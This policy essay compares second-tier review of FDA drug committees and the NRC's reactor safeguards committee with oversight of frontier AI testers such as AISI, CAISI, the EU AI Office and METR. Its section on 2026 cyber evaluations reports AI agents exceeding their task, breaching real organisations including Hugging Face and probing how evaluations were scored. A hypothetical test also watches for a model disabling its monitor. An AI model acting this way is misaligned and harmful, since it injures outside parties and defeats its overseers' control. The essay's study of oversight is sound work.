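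The evidence on whether conflicts of interest affect committee votes is mixed. A 2006 study led by Peter Lurie examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. More than a quarter of the members had disclosed a conflict. Excluding their votes would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the outcome of any meeting analysed. Zhang and colleagues' null result on conflicts is consistent with this finding.

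Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in *The Milbank Quarterly* compared how committee members with different types of financial ties voted from 1997 to 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose product was under review voted for it about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members overall. The figure was 84 percent for those who sat on that company's advisory boards. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency. The pattern does not prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may hire experts who already believe in its product. This distinction makes little practical difference to a committee's independence, since a panel full of people who already favor a product is a poor check on it.

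These findings favour a rule against particular ties over a general ban. An expert who has consulted for five rival companies may be a reasonable risk. In January 2025 the FDA granted a waiver to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competitors of the company under review, which would, if anything, give the member a reason to favour rejection. The risk is greater when six people on a panel casting 15 votes have sold the products in question. Lurie's data came from committees where conflicts rarely decided a vote, so they are weak evidence that conflicts are harmless on a panel where the conflicted members provided most of the majority.

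An expert can also contribute without voting. The FDA invites guest speakers, who must disclose their interests to the agency but need no formal waiver. At 17 meetings of the opioid committees, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests. The peptide panel could have heard from clinic owners as guest speakers, along with the many who spoke during the public comment period. A persuasive speaker can still sway a committee, so members need to know who is paying the speaker. GAO found that the FDA had not published how it decides which speakers have conflicts or whether those speakers may take part.

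## Are second reviews worth their cost and delay?

Even a committee with no conflicts of interest costs money and takes time. Nuclear companies pay for much of the ACRS's work through fees, and some have long complained that they pay for the same review twice. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows what the committee does.

*Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) presents the most detailed version of this complaint. The study was written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, and draws on over 100 hours of interviews with more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former NRC commissioners and former NRC staff. One co-author, Jeffrey Merrifield, was an NRC commissioner and later a lawyer in licensing cases. The study therefore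 leans towards the companies' point of view, though many of its interviewees had worked for the NRC or served on the committee. The interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, but most wanted it to do less.

### The case against reviewing everything

When Congress made the committee's reviews compulsory in 1957, the AEC had little experience and almost every reactor was a new kind. The NRC has since licensed more than 100 light-water reactors, the standard type cooled by ordinary water. Emche and colleagues argue that many NRC staff now know these designs at least as well as some committee members do. Yet the committee must still by law review every application to build or operate a power reactor, including one for the tenth copy of a design it has already examined.

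The committee also hears many things twice, first in a subcommittee and then in a full meeting. It holds about 50 subcommittee meetings and 10 full meetings a year. A subcommittee is supposed to have three to six members, but at seven subcommittee meetings in the late summer and autumn of 2022, attendance ranged from seven to nine. Only eight members attended the full meeting that October, so mostly the same people would have sat through both stages.

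The annual fees that nuclear companies pay include the committee's own costs, about $5 million to $5.5 million a year. The NRC also bills each applicant directly for the time NRC staff spend preparing for and attending committee meetings on the applicant's project. Interviewees said the staff prepared excessively, sometimes with several rehearsals for one meeting, because some members questioned them as if they were defending a doctoral thesis. Others said members asked about things that interested them personally but had no bearing on safety.

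Delay can cost an applicant more than the fees do. The committee plans its calendar months ahead, and a project that misses its slot may wait several months for another. Some interviewees feared that routine applications would fill the calendar just as companies submitted designs for new kinds of reactor. Some also blamed the committee for slowing the move to digital control systems in nuclear plants. If they are right, a second review can make plants less safe by keeping older equipment in service.

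The study does not measure how many months the committee adds to a typical review, and some of the delay it describes begins with the staff. Their agreement with the committee requires them to deliver documents four weeks before a meeting, and they often miss that deadline.

Another complaint in the study is that members reopened questions the staff and the company thought they had settled months earlier. This may waste time, but a second-tier body has to do it to catch anything. The boron problem at NuScale surfaced after the staff had closed all their own questions.

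Emche and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that every comparable foreign regulator manages without an equivalent of the ACRS. France's nuclear regulator consults a standing group of outside experts on reactors, and Germany has a Reactor Safety Commission that advises its federal government.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, made a similar argument about medicines. He called committee meetings on individual drugs redundant, said they were a lot of work for the company and the agency, and wanted to use committees for broader questions instead. The Vascepa, Aduhelm and camizestrant reviews partly support him, because FDA staff had already written down the main doubt in all three. A general meeting on when a blood test can stand in for a real benefit might also help with dozens of drugs at once. But it would not have shown outsiders, as the committee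 vote on Aduhelm did, that the officials who favoured the drug were nearly alone in their reading of its trials.

### Recommendations short of ending compulsory review

Many of the study's proposals would make the committee more efficient without reducing what it reviews. Emche and colleagues suggest merging duplicate meetings, making the four-week deadline firm and publicly postponing the meeting if the staff miss it. They also want short informal briefings early in a review, when questions take less work to answer. They would stop charging companies for the committee's costs and the staff's preparation for its meetings, and give the committee's support office a larger budget.

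They recommend about ten members from a wider range of backgrounds, normally serving no more than two four-year terms. In 2023, six of the ten members had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or had other ties to it, which makes them more likely to miss the same problems.

Other proposals would give the agency more control over the committee that reviews its work. The commissioners would help choose the committee's chair, set timetables for its reviews and tell it which subjects to leave alone. Congress would stop requiring the committee to review every application. A committee can be efficient without any of these changes, and each would make it easier for the agency to avoid difficult questions.

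### What the NRC is changing

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, cut the committee to its statutory minimum and set deadlines for the NRC's licensing decisions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules built around those deadlines, with an 18-month schedule for most of the complex cases. A three-month wait for a committee meeting would take a sixth of that time.

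The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the committee rule, which appeared on 17 November 2026, limits the committee to reviews that the NRC considers legally required. The NRC will no longer have to send the committee plant licence renewal applications. The rule also drops wording that let the Commission refer changes to existing permits and licences to the committee, although the Commission can still request a particular review. The committee will no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and it loses the right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days.

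The rule sets a new minimum of seven members. The committee has had nine for the past year, so it could lose two, but the minimum offers some protection against empty seats.

The rule also excludes subjects that the NRC considers unrelated or tangential to a plant's safety, such as physical security and off-site emergency planning. Yet interviewees told Emche and colleagues that the committee's review of smaller emergency planning zones for advanced reactors was one of its successes. The NRC may now consider a similar question outside the committee's remit.

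The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. Such comments can delay a rule without stopping it. The NRC (2026) said it had received eleven comments on an earlier direct final rule and had withdrawn the part on protecting reactors against aircraft crashes. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the agency adopted a revised version of that part three months later.

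The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new rule, calling it "reflective of our mission" in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). His support is some evidence in the rule's favor, because he knows how the members spend their time. But the Commission that wrote the rule also decides which members serve another term, which weakens that evidence.

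The Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act would go further. Representative Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee introduced it in July 2026. Of the six nuclear bills a House subcommittee considered that month, it drew the sharpest disagreement, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters). The subcommittee still advanced it by voice vote. The full House passed it in November (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and it is now before the Senate. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

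### Who decides what is novel?

Under the November rule, the NRC committee must still by law receive every new reactor application, but it has some freedom to decide which parts deserve attention. It already works selectively. In a July 2026 letter on a large package of proposed licensing rules, it explained that it had used its own flowchart to identify the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" aspects of five topics.

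The bill would move that choice to the agency. According to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, the committee would review an application only if the NRC decided that it should. The committee could still recommend safety issues to the Commission for further review, which partly makes up for the loss, but it would first have to learn about a problem in an application it had not been sent. Referral would work much as it does at the FDA, where the share of new drugs that reach a committee has fallen sharply.

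In practice the commissioners would probably rely on their staff to say what was new. Emche and colleagues recommend that the staff identify a design's novel features before the committee sees it and rank its systems by their importance to safety. That would help the members prepare, and it would be harmless if they could add to the list. If they could not, the first tier would set the agenda for the second, and a compromise that the staff considered routine would stay off that agenda.

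The NRC's announcement uses the phrase "truly novel or noteworthy", while the committee's letter has "and" instead of "or". A serious problem in an ordinary reactor qualifies under the first wording but may not under the second. Harshbarger described a stricter test in the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*. She said the committee should concentrate on issues that are novel, important to safety, directly related to reactor design and not "previously acted upon by the Committee". Under her test, someone could argue that the committee had already acted on NuScale's recovery problem, although it had only postponed dealing with it.

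Aviation shows how a test of novelty can fail. MCAS was new and critical to safety, but the FAA saw it as a small part of a familiar aircraft. The later rule on project teams has the same gap for modified airliners.

### Would the known cases have reached the committee?

| Case | Would a "novel issues only" rule have sent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 2020 | Yes | The design was new, and the committee chose boron as a focus itself |
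| Core melt, 1966 | Doubtful | The reactors were larger versions of known types |
| Containment pressure, 2009–2011 | Only at the Commission's request | It concerned running plants and well-understood physics |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Probably not | Similar plants were already running |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | No | It concerned the inspection date of a running plant |

The rule would still have allowed the committee's best-documented catch, since Emche and colleagues give NuScale's original design as an example of what the committee should review. It is less clear whether the committee would have reviewed Dresden-3 in 1966. That reactor was nearly a copy of Dresden-2, which the committee had already examined, so a strict rule against repeat reviews could have excluded it. An official might reasonably have decided that the large core was new enough to need review, but that decision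 would have depended on whether the official already suspected that size was the problem.

Compulsory review did not help in the last two cases in the table. It covered Three Mile Island but did not prevent the accident, and it did not extend to Davis-Besse. Supporters of a narrower role can fairly say that committee members have more time to find such problems when they spend less on routine applications.

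Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, called the committee "a needed body" in June 2026 and told Congress that it could concentrate on new issues without losing its curiosity. Merrifield told the same hearing that nobody involved wanted to abolish the committee and that the Commission had found its second opinions on hard technical questions very useful, according to the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*.

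NuScale is good evidence for their view because the committee found the boron problem after narrowing its review. But the committee chose that focus itself, and the law guaranteed that it would see the design.

A narrower role might give members more time for difficult questions, but they could easily lose it if the committee shrank. As a rough calculation, nine members working 100 days a year have 900 days between them. If routine matters take up a third of that time, dropping them would raise the time available for difficult questions from 600 days to 900. If the NRC then let the committee shrink to seven members, the total would fall to 700 days, erasing most of the gain.

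The November rule also removes some of the committee's means of pursuing problems in familiar plants. The Kemeny Commission had proposed requiring fewer reviews while giving the committee a stronger power to start rulemakings. The NRC granted a weaker right instead, and it is now ending that right while cutting back the required reviews.

The claim that the committee duplicates the staff's work also depends on the staff staying as experienced as they were in 2023. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the NRC had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* reports that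 Crowell also worried whether the agency would have the right skills to review advanced reactors, and that Commissioner Douglas Weaver answered that it was fundamentally changing how it does licensing. Weaver may be right about the methods, but a less experienced team needs a second review more.

### How large are the savings?

The NRC estimates that the November rule will save $16.1 million before discounting, or between about $354,000 and $390,000 a year depending on the discount rate. Dividing the total by the yearly figures suggests a period of 40 years or more. The yearly savings are about 7 percent of what the committee cost in 2023, and less than half of one percent of the nearly $80 million that the agency's proposed 2027 budget would cut from the previous year's.

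Fees are therefore a weak reason for the change, and delay is potentially a much stronger one. If a company has borrowed a billion dollars at 7 percent to build a plant, each month of waiting costs almost $6 million in interest, more than the committee's annual budget. This applies mainly to a finished plant waiting for permission to operate. A company waiting for a construction permit has usually spent far less, and the committee causes a delay only if everything else is ready. The NRC's estimate is so small that the agency either left out most of this cost or assumed the rule would prevent very little delay.

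Late repairs and accidents cost far more than second reviews. NuScale could add holes to its reactor's riser for less than it would have cost to alter a finished plant, because the reactor existed only on paper. Boeing had to change the MAX's software after delivering hundreds of the aircraft, and the grounding cost it roughly $20 billion. FirstEnergy spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement power after the discovery at Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

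These sums make it possible to work out how much extra risk would cancel the savings:

break-even increase in yearly risk = yearly saving ÷ cost of the accident

At a saving of $390,000 a year, the rule would lose money if it raised the annual chance of a $1 billion accident somewhere in the United States by more than about 1 in 2,600. For an accident as expensive as Fukushima, the threshold is about 1 in 490,000. Spread over the roughly 94 American power reactors, that is 1 in 46 million per reactor, which is far too small to measure.

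The calculation does not show that the rule is a mistake, because the reviews it ends may have had no effect on the chance of an accident. A handful of famous cases cannot show whether the reviews had an effect, or how often the committee's questions led to a worse design or kept better equipment out of a plant. The NRC could learn more at little cost by recording, for each review, how many days the committee added to the schedule and what the applicant or the staff changed as a result.

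## Who checks the teams that review frontier AI systems today?

The NRC has second reviews whose effects it could measure, but nearly all review of frontier AI is first-tier. Even first-tier review is new. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first government team of its kind, was set up in November 2023.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It tests models before release for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and checks how well their safeguards hold up. Developers give it access to the models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but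 point out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model.

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out.

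Two institutes that test the same model separately are a rough check on each other, because one may find what the other missed. Britain can do less of this checking if it has to wait until the Americans finish. Shared software also weakens the check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. This makes their results easier to compare, but a flaw in Inspect could cause the same errors in all of them.

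AISI does publish results on named models. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats from AISI's report. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfiguration had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But bigger budgets or a human guide might have made the models more successful.

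An American security company had helped to build that network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence authority, had helped to review its security design. The mistake therefore got past several groups of specialists, although a design review would not necessarily cover how the equipment was later set up. To its credit, AISI disclosed the mistake itself.

No law gives an outside body the job of re-examining AISI's findings. Ministers can presumably overrule the institute as they can any other part of a department, and they have some say over what it publishes. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to release a letter briefing him on growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will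 be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham wanted the public to see AISI's views, but a future prime minister might not.

AISI explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers and would rather work out best practice with them. This is probably the only realistic approach for a team with no legal powers. But AISI may later have to judge companies that followed practices it helped to write, much as FDA staff judge trials they advised on.

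Burnham has proposed four international guardrails for AI. One of them, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. This would strengthen the first tier. He has also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could act on a second-tier body's advice, but its members are politicians.

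### The US centre

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for safety and capability. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets.

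In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a system for examining frontier models before release, to which companies submit models voluntarily. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House finished the framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the tests' metrics or a starting date. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model must do to pass or whether passing means anything.

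CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. The centre has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

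Some people think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House might alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes, though no evidence has emerged that it has done so. If CAISSI's staff found a serious problem and a political appointee thought they were exaggerating, outsiders would have no published finding to compare with the final decision. White House officials can overrule the first tier, but they are not a separate group of experts examining its evidence.

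Other American bodies now deal with AI risk in general. Trump has commissioned a report from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write another, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Neither assignment, as announced, involves checking CAISSI's conclusions about a particular model. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would work.

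### The EU AI Office and METR

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than AISI or CAISI. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice send the Office reports on the risks of their most capable models.

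The EU AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets, which limits what it can publish. A company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This gives firms a remedy if the Office is too strict, but a firm that has persuaded the Office to accept weak evidence has no reason to sue.

METR, a non-profit research organization in California, is one of the best-known outside evaluators. Much of its work measures the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own. Companies give METR access to unreleased models under agreements that determine what it can publish. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers cannot check whether this requirement changed the report.

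Nobody has formal authority to overrule METR or a duty to re-examine its work. Other researchers can criticize its published methods, but they can seldom repeat a test that relied on private access to a model or on confidential company information.

### The EU's scientific panel

The closest thing to a second tier is the scientific panel of independent experts that Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up to support enforcement. Under a Commission regulation of March 2025, the Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI providers, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests.

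The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. Under Article 90 it can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. It can do this without waiting for the Office to refer a model, and it can ask the Commission to demand information it needs from a developer.

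The panel has an advantage over the FDA's committees, which see only what the agency sends them. It could issue an alert about a new model even if the AI Office had read the developer's report and was satisfied with it. The Office would then have a dated warning from its own experts.

But the Act does not require the Office to send the panel its conclusions, so the panel's members may never learn what the Office originally asked a developer for or what it accepted. The ACRS, by contrast, routinely receives the staff's report. An alert also concerns a model, not the quality of the Office's review. Article 90 allows the Commission to open an investigation after an alert but does not require it to.

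The panel is also closer to the first tier than its name suggests, because the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf. A member who had evaluated a model could hardly give an independent second opinion on it, but the panel can have up to 60 experts and could probably find someone else.

No qualified alert appears to have been made public so far. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models are only a few months old, so this is weak evidence of how willing the panel is to use its own powers. An alert might also remain confidential, because the Act requires the AI Office to tell the member states' representatives what it does next, but not to publish the alert.

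### Rules for auditors in California and Illinois

California has done more than any other state to regulate AI reviewers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Both concern "covered" audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits after that. An executive order later that month brought some deadlines forward. The registry should now open in 2027, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both May and December as the deadline.

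AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or accepting an assignment if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't use anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, and auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

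SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, "independent verification organization", for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Credentialed auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and any funding that could affect their independence.

These are sensible protections, and some of them would have excluded members of the FDA's peptide panel. But under the rules Mondaq describes, the agency checks whether an auditor is qualified, independent and careful with records, and has no duty to check whether the auditor was right about a model. An auditor with no financial conflict can still accept a weak argument after months of friendly meetings. The ten-year archive might help reveal this later, if "supporting documents" includes earlier drafts and letters to the company.

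The legislature had considered a stronger body, a standing AI commission that would have written standards for assessing models and procedures for suspending auditors. The California State Assembly described it in an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later gave that work to the existing agency and to working groups. The commission would mainly have supervised auditors, so dropping it did not deprive California of a second-tier body.

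An even earlier version would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This probably reduces some of the pressure on auditors, because a company has less to gain from a lenient auditor.

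The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported them. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

Illinois's SB 315 does make audits compulsory, although the developer hires the auditor. It gives nobody the task of checking the auditor's conclusions.

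### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

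The accord's last promise somewhat resembles a second tier. Each company is to designate an independent committee of its board of directors, which will receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and make sure the problems are fixed. The committee sits above the reviewers and sees their conclusions, which is more than California's agency is required to do. However, directors owe their duties to the company, and the accord does not require them to understand AI testing or publish anything. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

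Two of the signatories had already promised something more specific. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see early test results and internal disagreements that never reach an outside tester. But they would still be first-tier reviewers, and their close contact with the company makes a second review more important. In his executive order, Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November on putting credentialed auditors inside frontier developers. State credentials might make it harder to choose auditors for their leniency, but the auditors would still work closely with the company they review.

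| Arrangement | Category | Could it re-examine a review team's conclusion about a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Partial second tier | Yes, through an alert, but nothing requires it to |
| California AB 1405 | Oversight of reviewers | It covers auditors' conduct and records |
| California SB 813 | Oversight of reviewers | It covers auditors' expertise and methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | First-tier review | No |
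| Accord: external auditor | First-tier review | No |
| Accord: board committee | Neither, because it is part of the company | Yes, on the company's behalf |
| Embedded evaluators | First-tier review | No |

### Tests that reached real people and companies

In 2026, several cyber evaluations harmed or endangered people who had nothing to do with them. AISI ran one of these in July, giving AI agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

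AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The NCSC supported this work, and AISI resumed most of its evaluations in early October. The public account of the incident comes from AISI, which wrote the incident report and decided what to change.

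Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach was in April, months before the public heard about it. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. In these cases too, the published account came from the company whose models were involved.

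The OpenAI case got more outside scrutiny. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's in late August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

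METR's investigation is a useful example of outsiders examining how someone else ran a test. But like an accident investigation, it began after the attack, and METR is itself a first-tier evaluator that depends on companies for access.

In the published accounts of these incidents, the people who ran the tests misjudged what the agents could reach or would do. Nothing suggests that a review team demanded stronger precautions and then gave way to a developer. The OpenAI evaluation was a developer's test of its own agents, so AISI's case is the clearest evidence about government reviewers. It shows that a well-funded and unusually open team can overlook a serious risk in its own work.

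### Has an AI review team accommodated a developer?

There appears to be no documented case of a review team lowering a standard because a company objected. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI doesn't qualify, because it came from a government and AISI did not lower a standard. CAISI's silence doesn't qualify either, because nobody outside it knows what its staff concluded or whether a company objected.

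This is weak evidence that the teams have resisted pressure from developers. AISI needs developers' goodwill to get models, and METR needs their permission. Either might reasonably accept a shorter test or less access than it wanted, since a limited test can still be better than none. Outsiders also lack the records that would reveal such a compromise, because AI review teams seldom publish their negotiations with developers, even when they publish their conclusions.

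In the older fields, this kind of evidence mostly came from people with access to internal files. The NRC's inspector general reconstructed the bargaining over Davis-Besse, and congressional investigators counted the FDA's contacts with Biogen. There seems to be no comparable published investigation of an AI developer's dealings with the team that tested its models.

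## How could a second-tier body for AI review be designed?

Nobody has documented an AI review team giving way to a developer, so this example is invented. In January, a government review team and a developer agree on eleven tests for a model that will be in training until May. In one test, the model would spend two weeks working inside a copy of the developer's internal network while evaluators watched for attempts to switch off the software that monitors the model. By March the copy is behind schedule, and waiting for it would delay the project by six weeks. On a video call, the team agrees to replace the test with written questions to the model about what it would do, although everyone on the call knows that the answers will be weaker evidence.

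A committee could still catch this in April, but only if somebody sent it the case, its members found out what happened in March, and an official answered them before May.

### What sends a case to the committee

The surest way to trigger committee review is a law that requires it for every frontier model, as US law does for new reactors. No official could then keep an awkward case from the committee, but the committee would have a heavier workload, because developers release far more models than utilities build reactors. Requiring review only for novel models would save time. However, the review team would probably decide which models were novel, and the team in the example could honestly describe its model as a routine successor to last year's.

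If cases are sampled at random, nobody chooses which ones are reviewed. Auditing offers a model for checking the sampled cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. As one inspection method, it suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

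Sampling is more likely to catch a repeated lapse than a single one. If each release has a 20 percent chance of selection, the committee will probably not see the model in the example. But if the team dropped the same test for all 13 models that a fast developer might release in a year, the committee would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹³) of seeing at least one of them.

A reviewer's dissent could also send a case to the second-tier committee. The NRC's non-concurrence procedure lets individual employees object in writing, but in the NuScale review the objection went to a supervisor who shared the staff's view. For AI, objections should go straight to the committee. This would require almost no extra resources, but it wouldn't help when all the reviewers agree.

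A better way to detect a regulator accommodating a developer would be to send the second-tier body any change that weakens an agreed evaluation plan, along with the original and revised plans. The FDA has part of this rule, since changes to a trial under a special protocol assessment generally have to be in writing but don't have to go to an advisory committee.

Review teams might respond by writing vague plans, so that nothing counts as a change. A committee that reviewed the plans at the start could send vague ones back, and a random sample would expose some unreported changes. These two triggers and a route for dissent would probably catch more than a novelty test and require much less work than reviewing everything.

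### When the committee looks

FDA committees saw the Aduhelm and camizestrant trials too late to fix them, which is a good reason to review the evaluation plan before the evaluation is run. A committee that had read the January plan would know why the team wanted the two-week test. If the team later dropped the test, the committee could object while there was still time to run it.

Some developers are starting to write the documents that an early review would need. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers'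 intentions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The committee could give the finished safety case to members who did not approve the plan, so that nobody has to criticize their own earlier advice. Reviewers could also assess the risks individually before discussing them, to avoid group-think, as Barrett and colleagues recommend in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

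A review of the finished safety case can draw on real results, but the proposed time limits are tight. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in July that developers share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a highly capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

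Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on their review, or roughly 80 working days. Doing the same work in 14 days would take eight people working full time, or about four if they had 30 days. The first-tier team also needs those days for its own tests, so a committee that waits for the team to finish might have very little time left.

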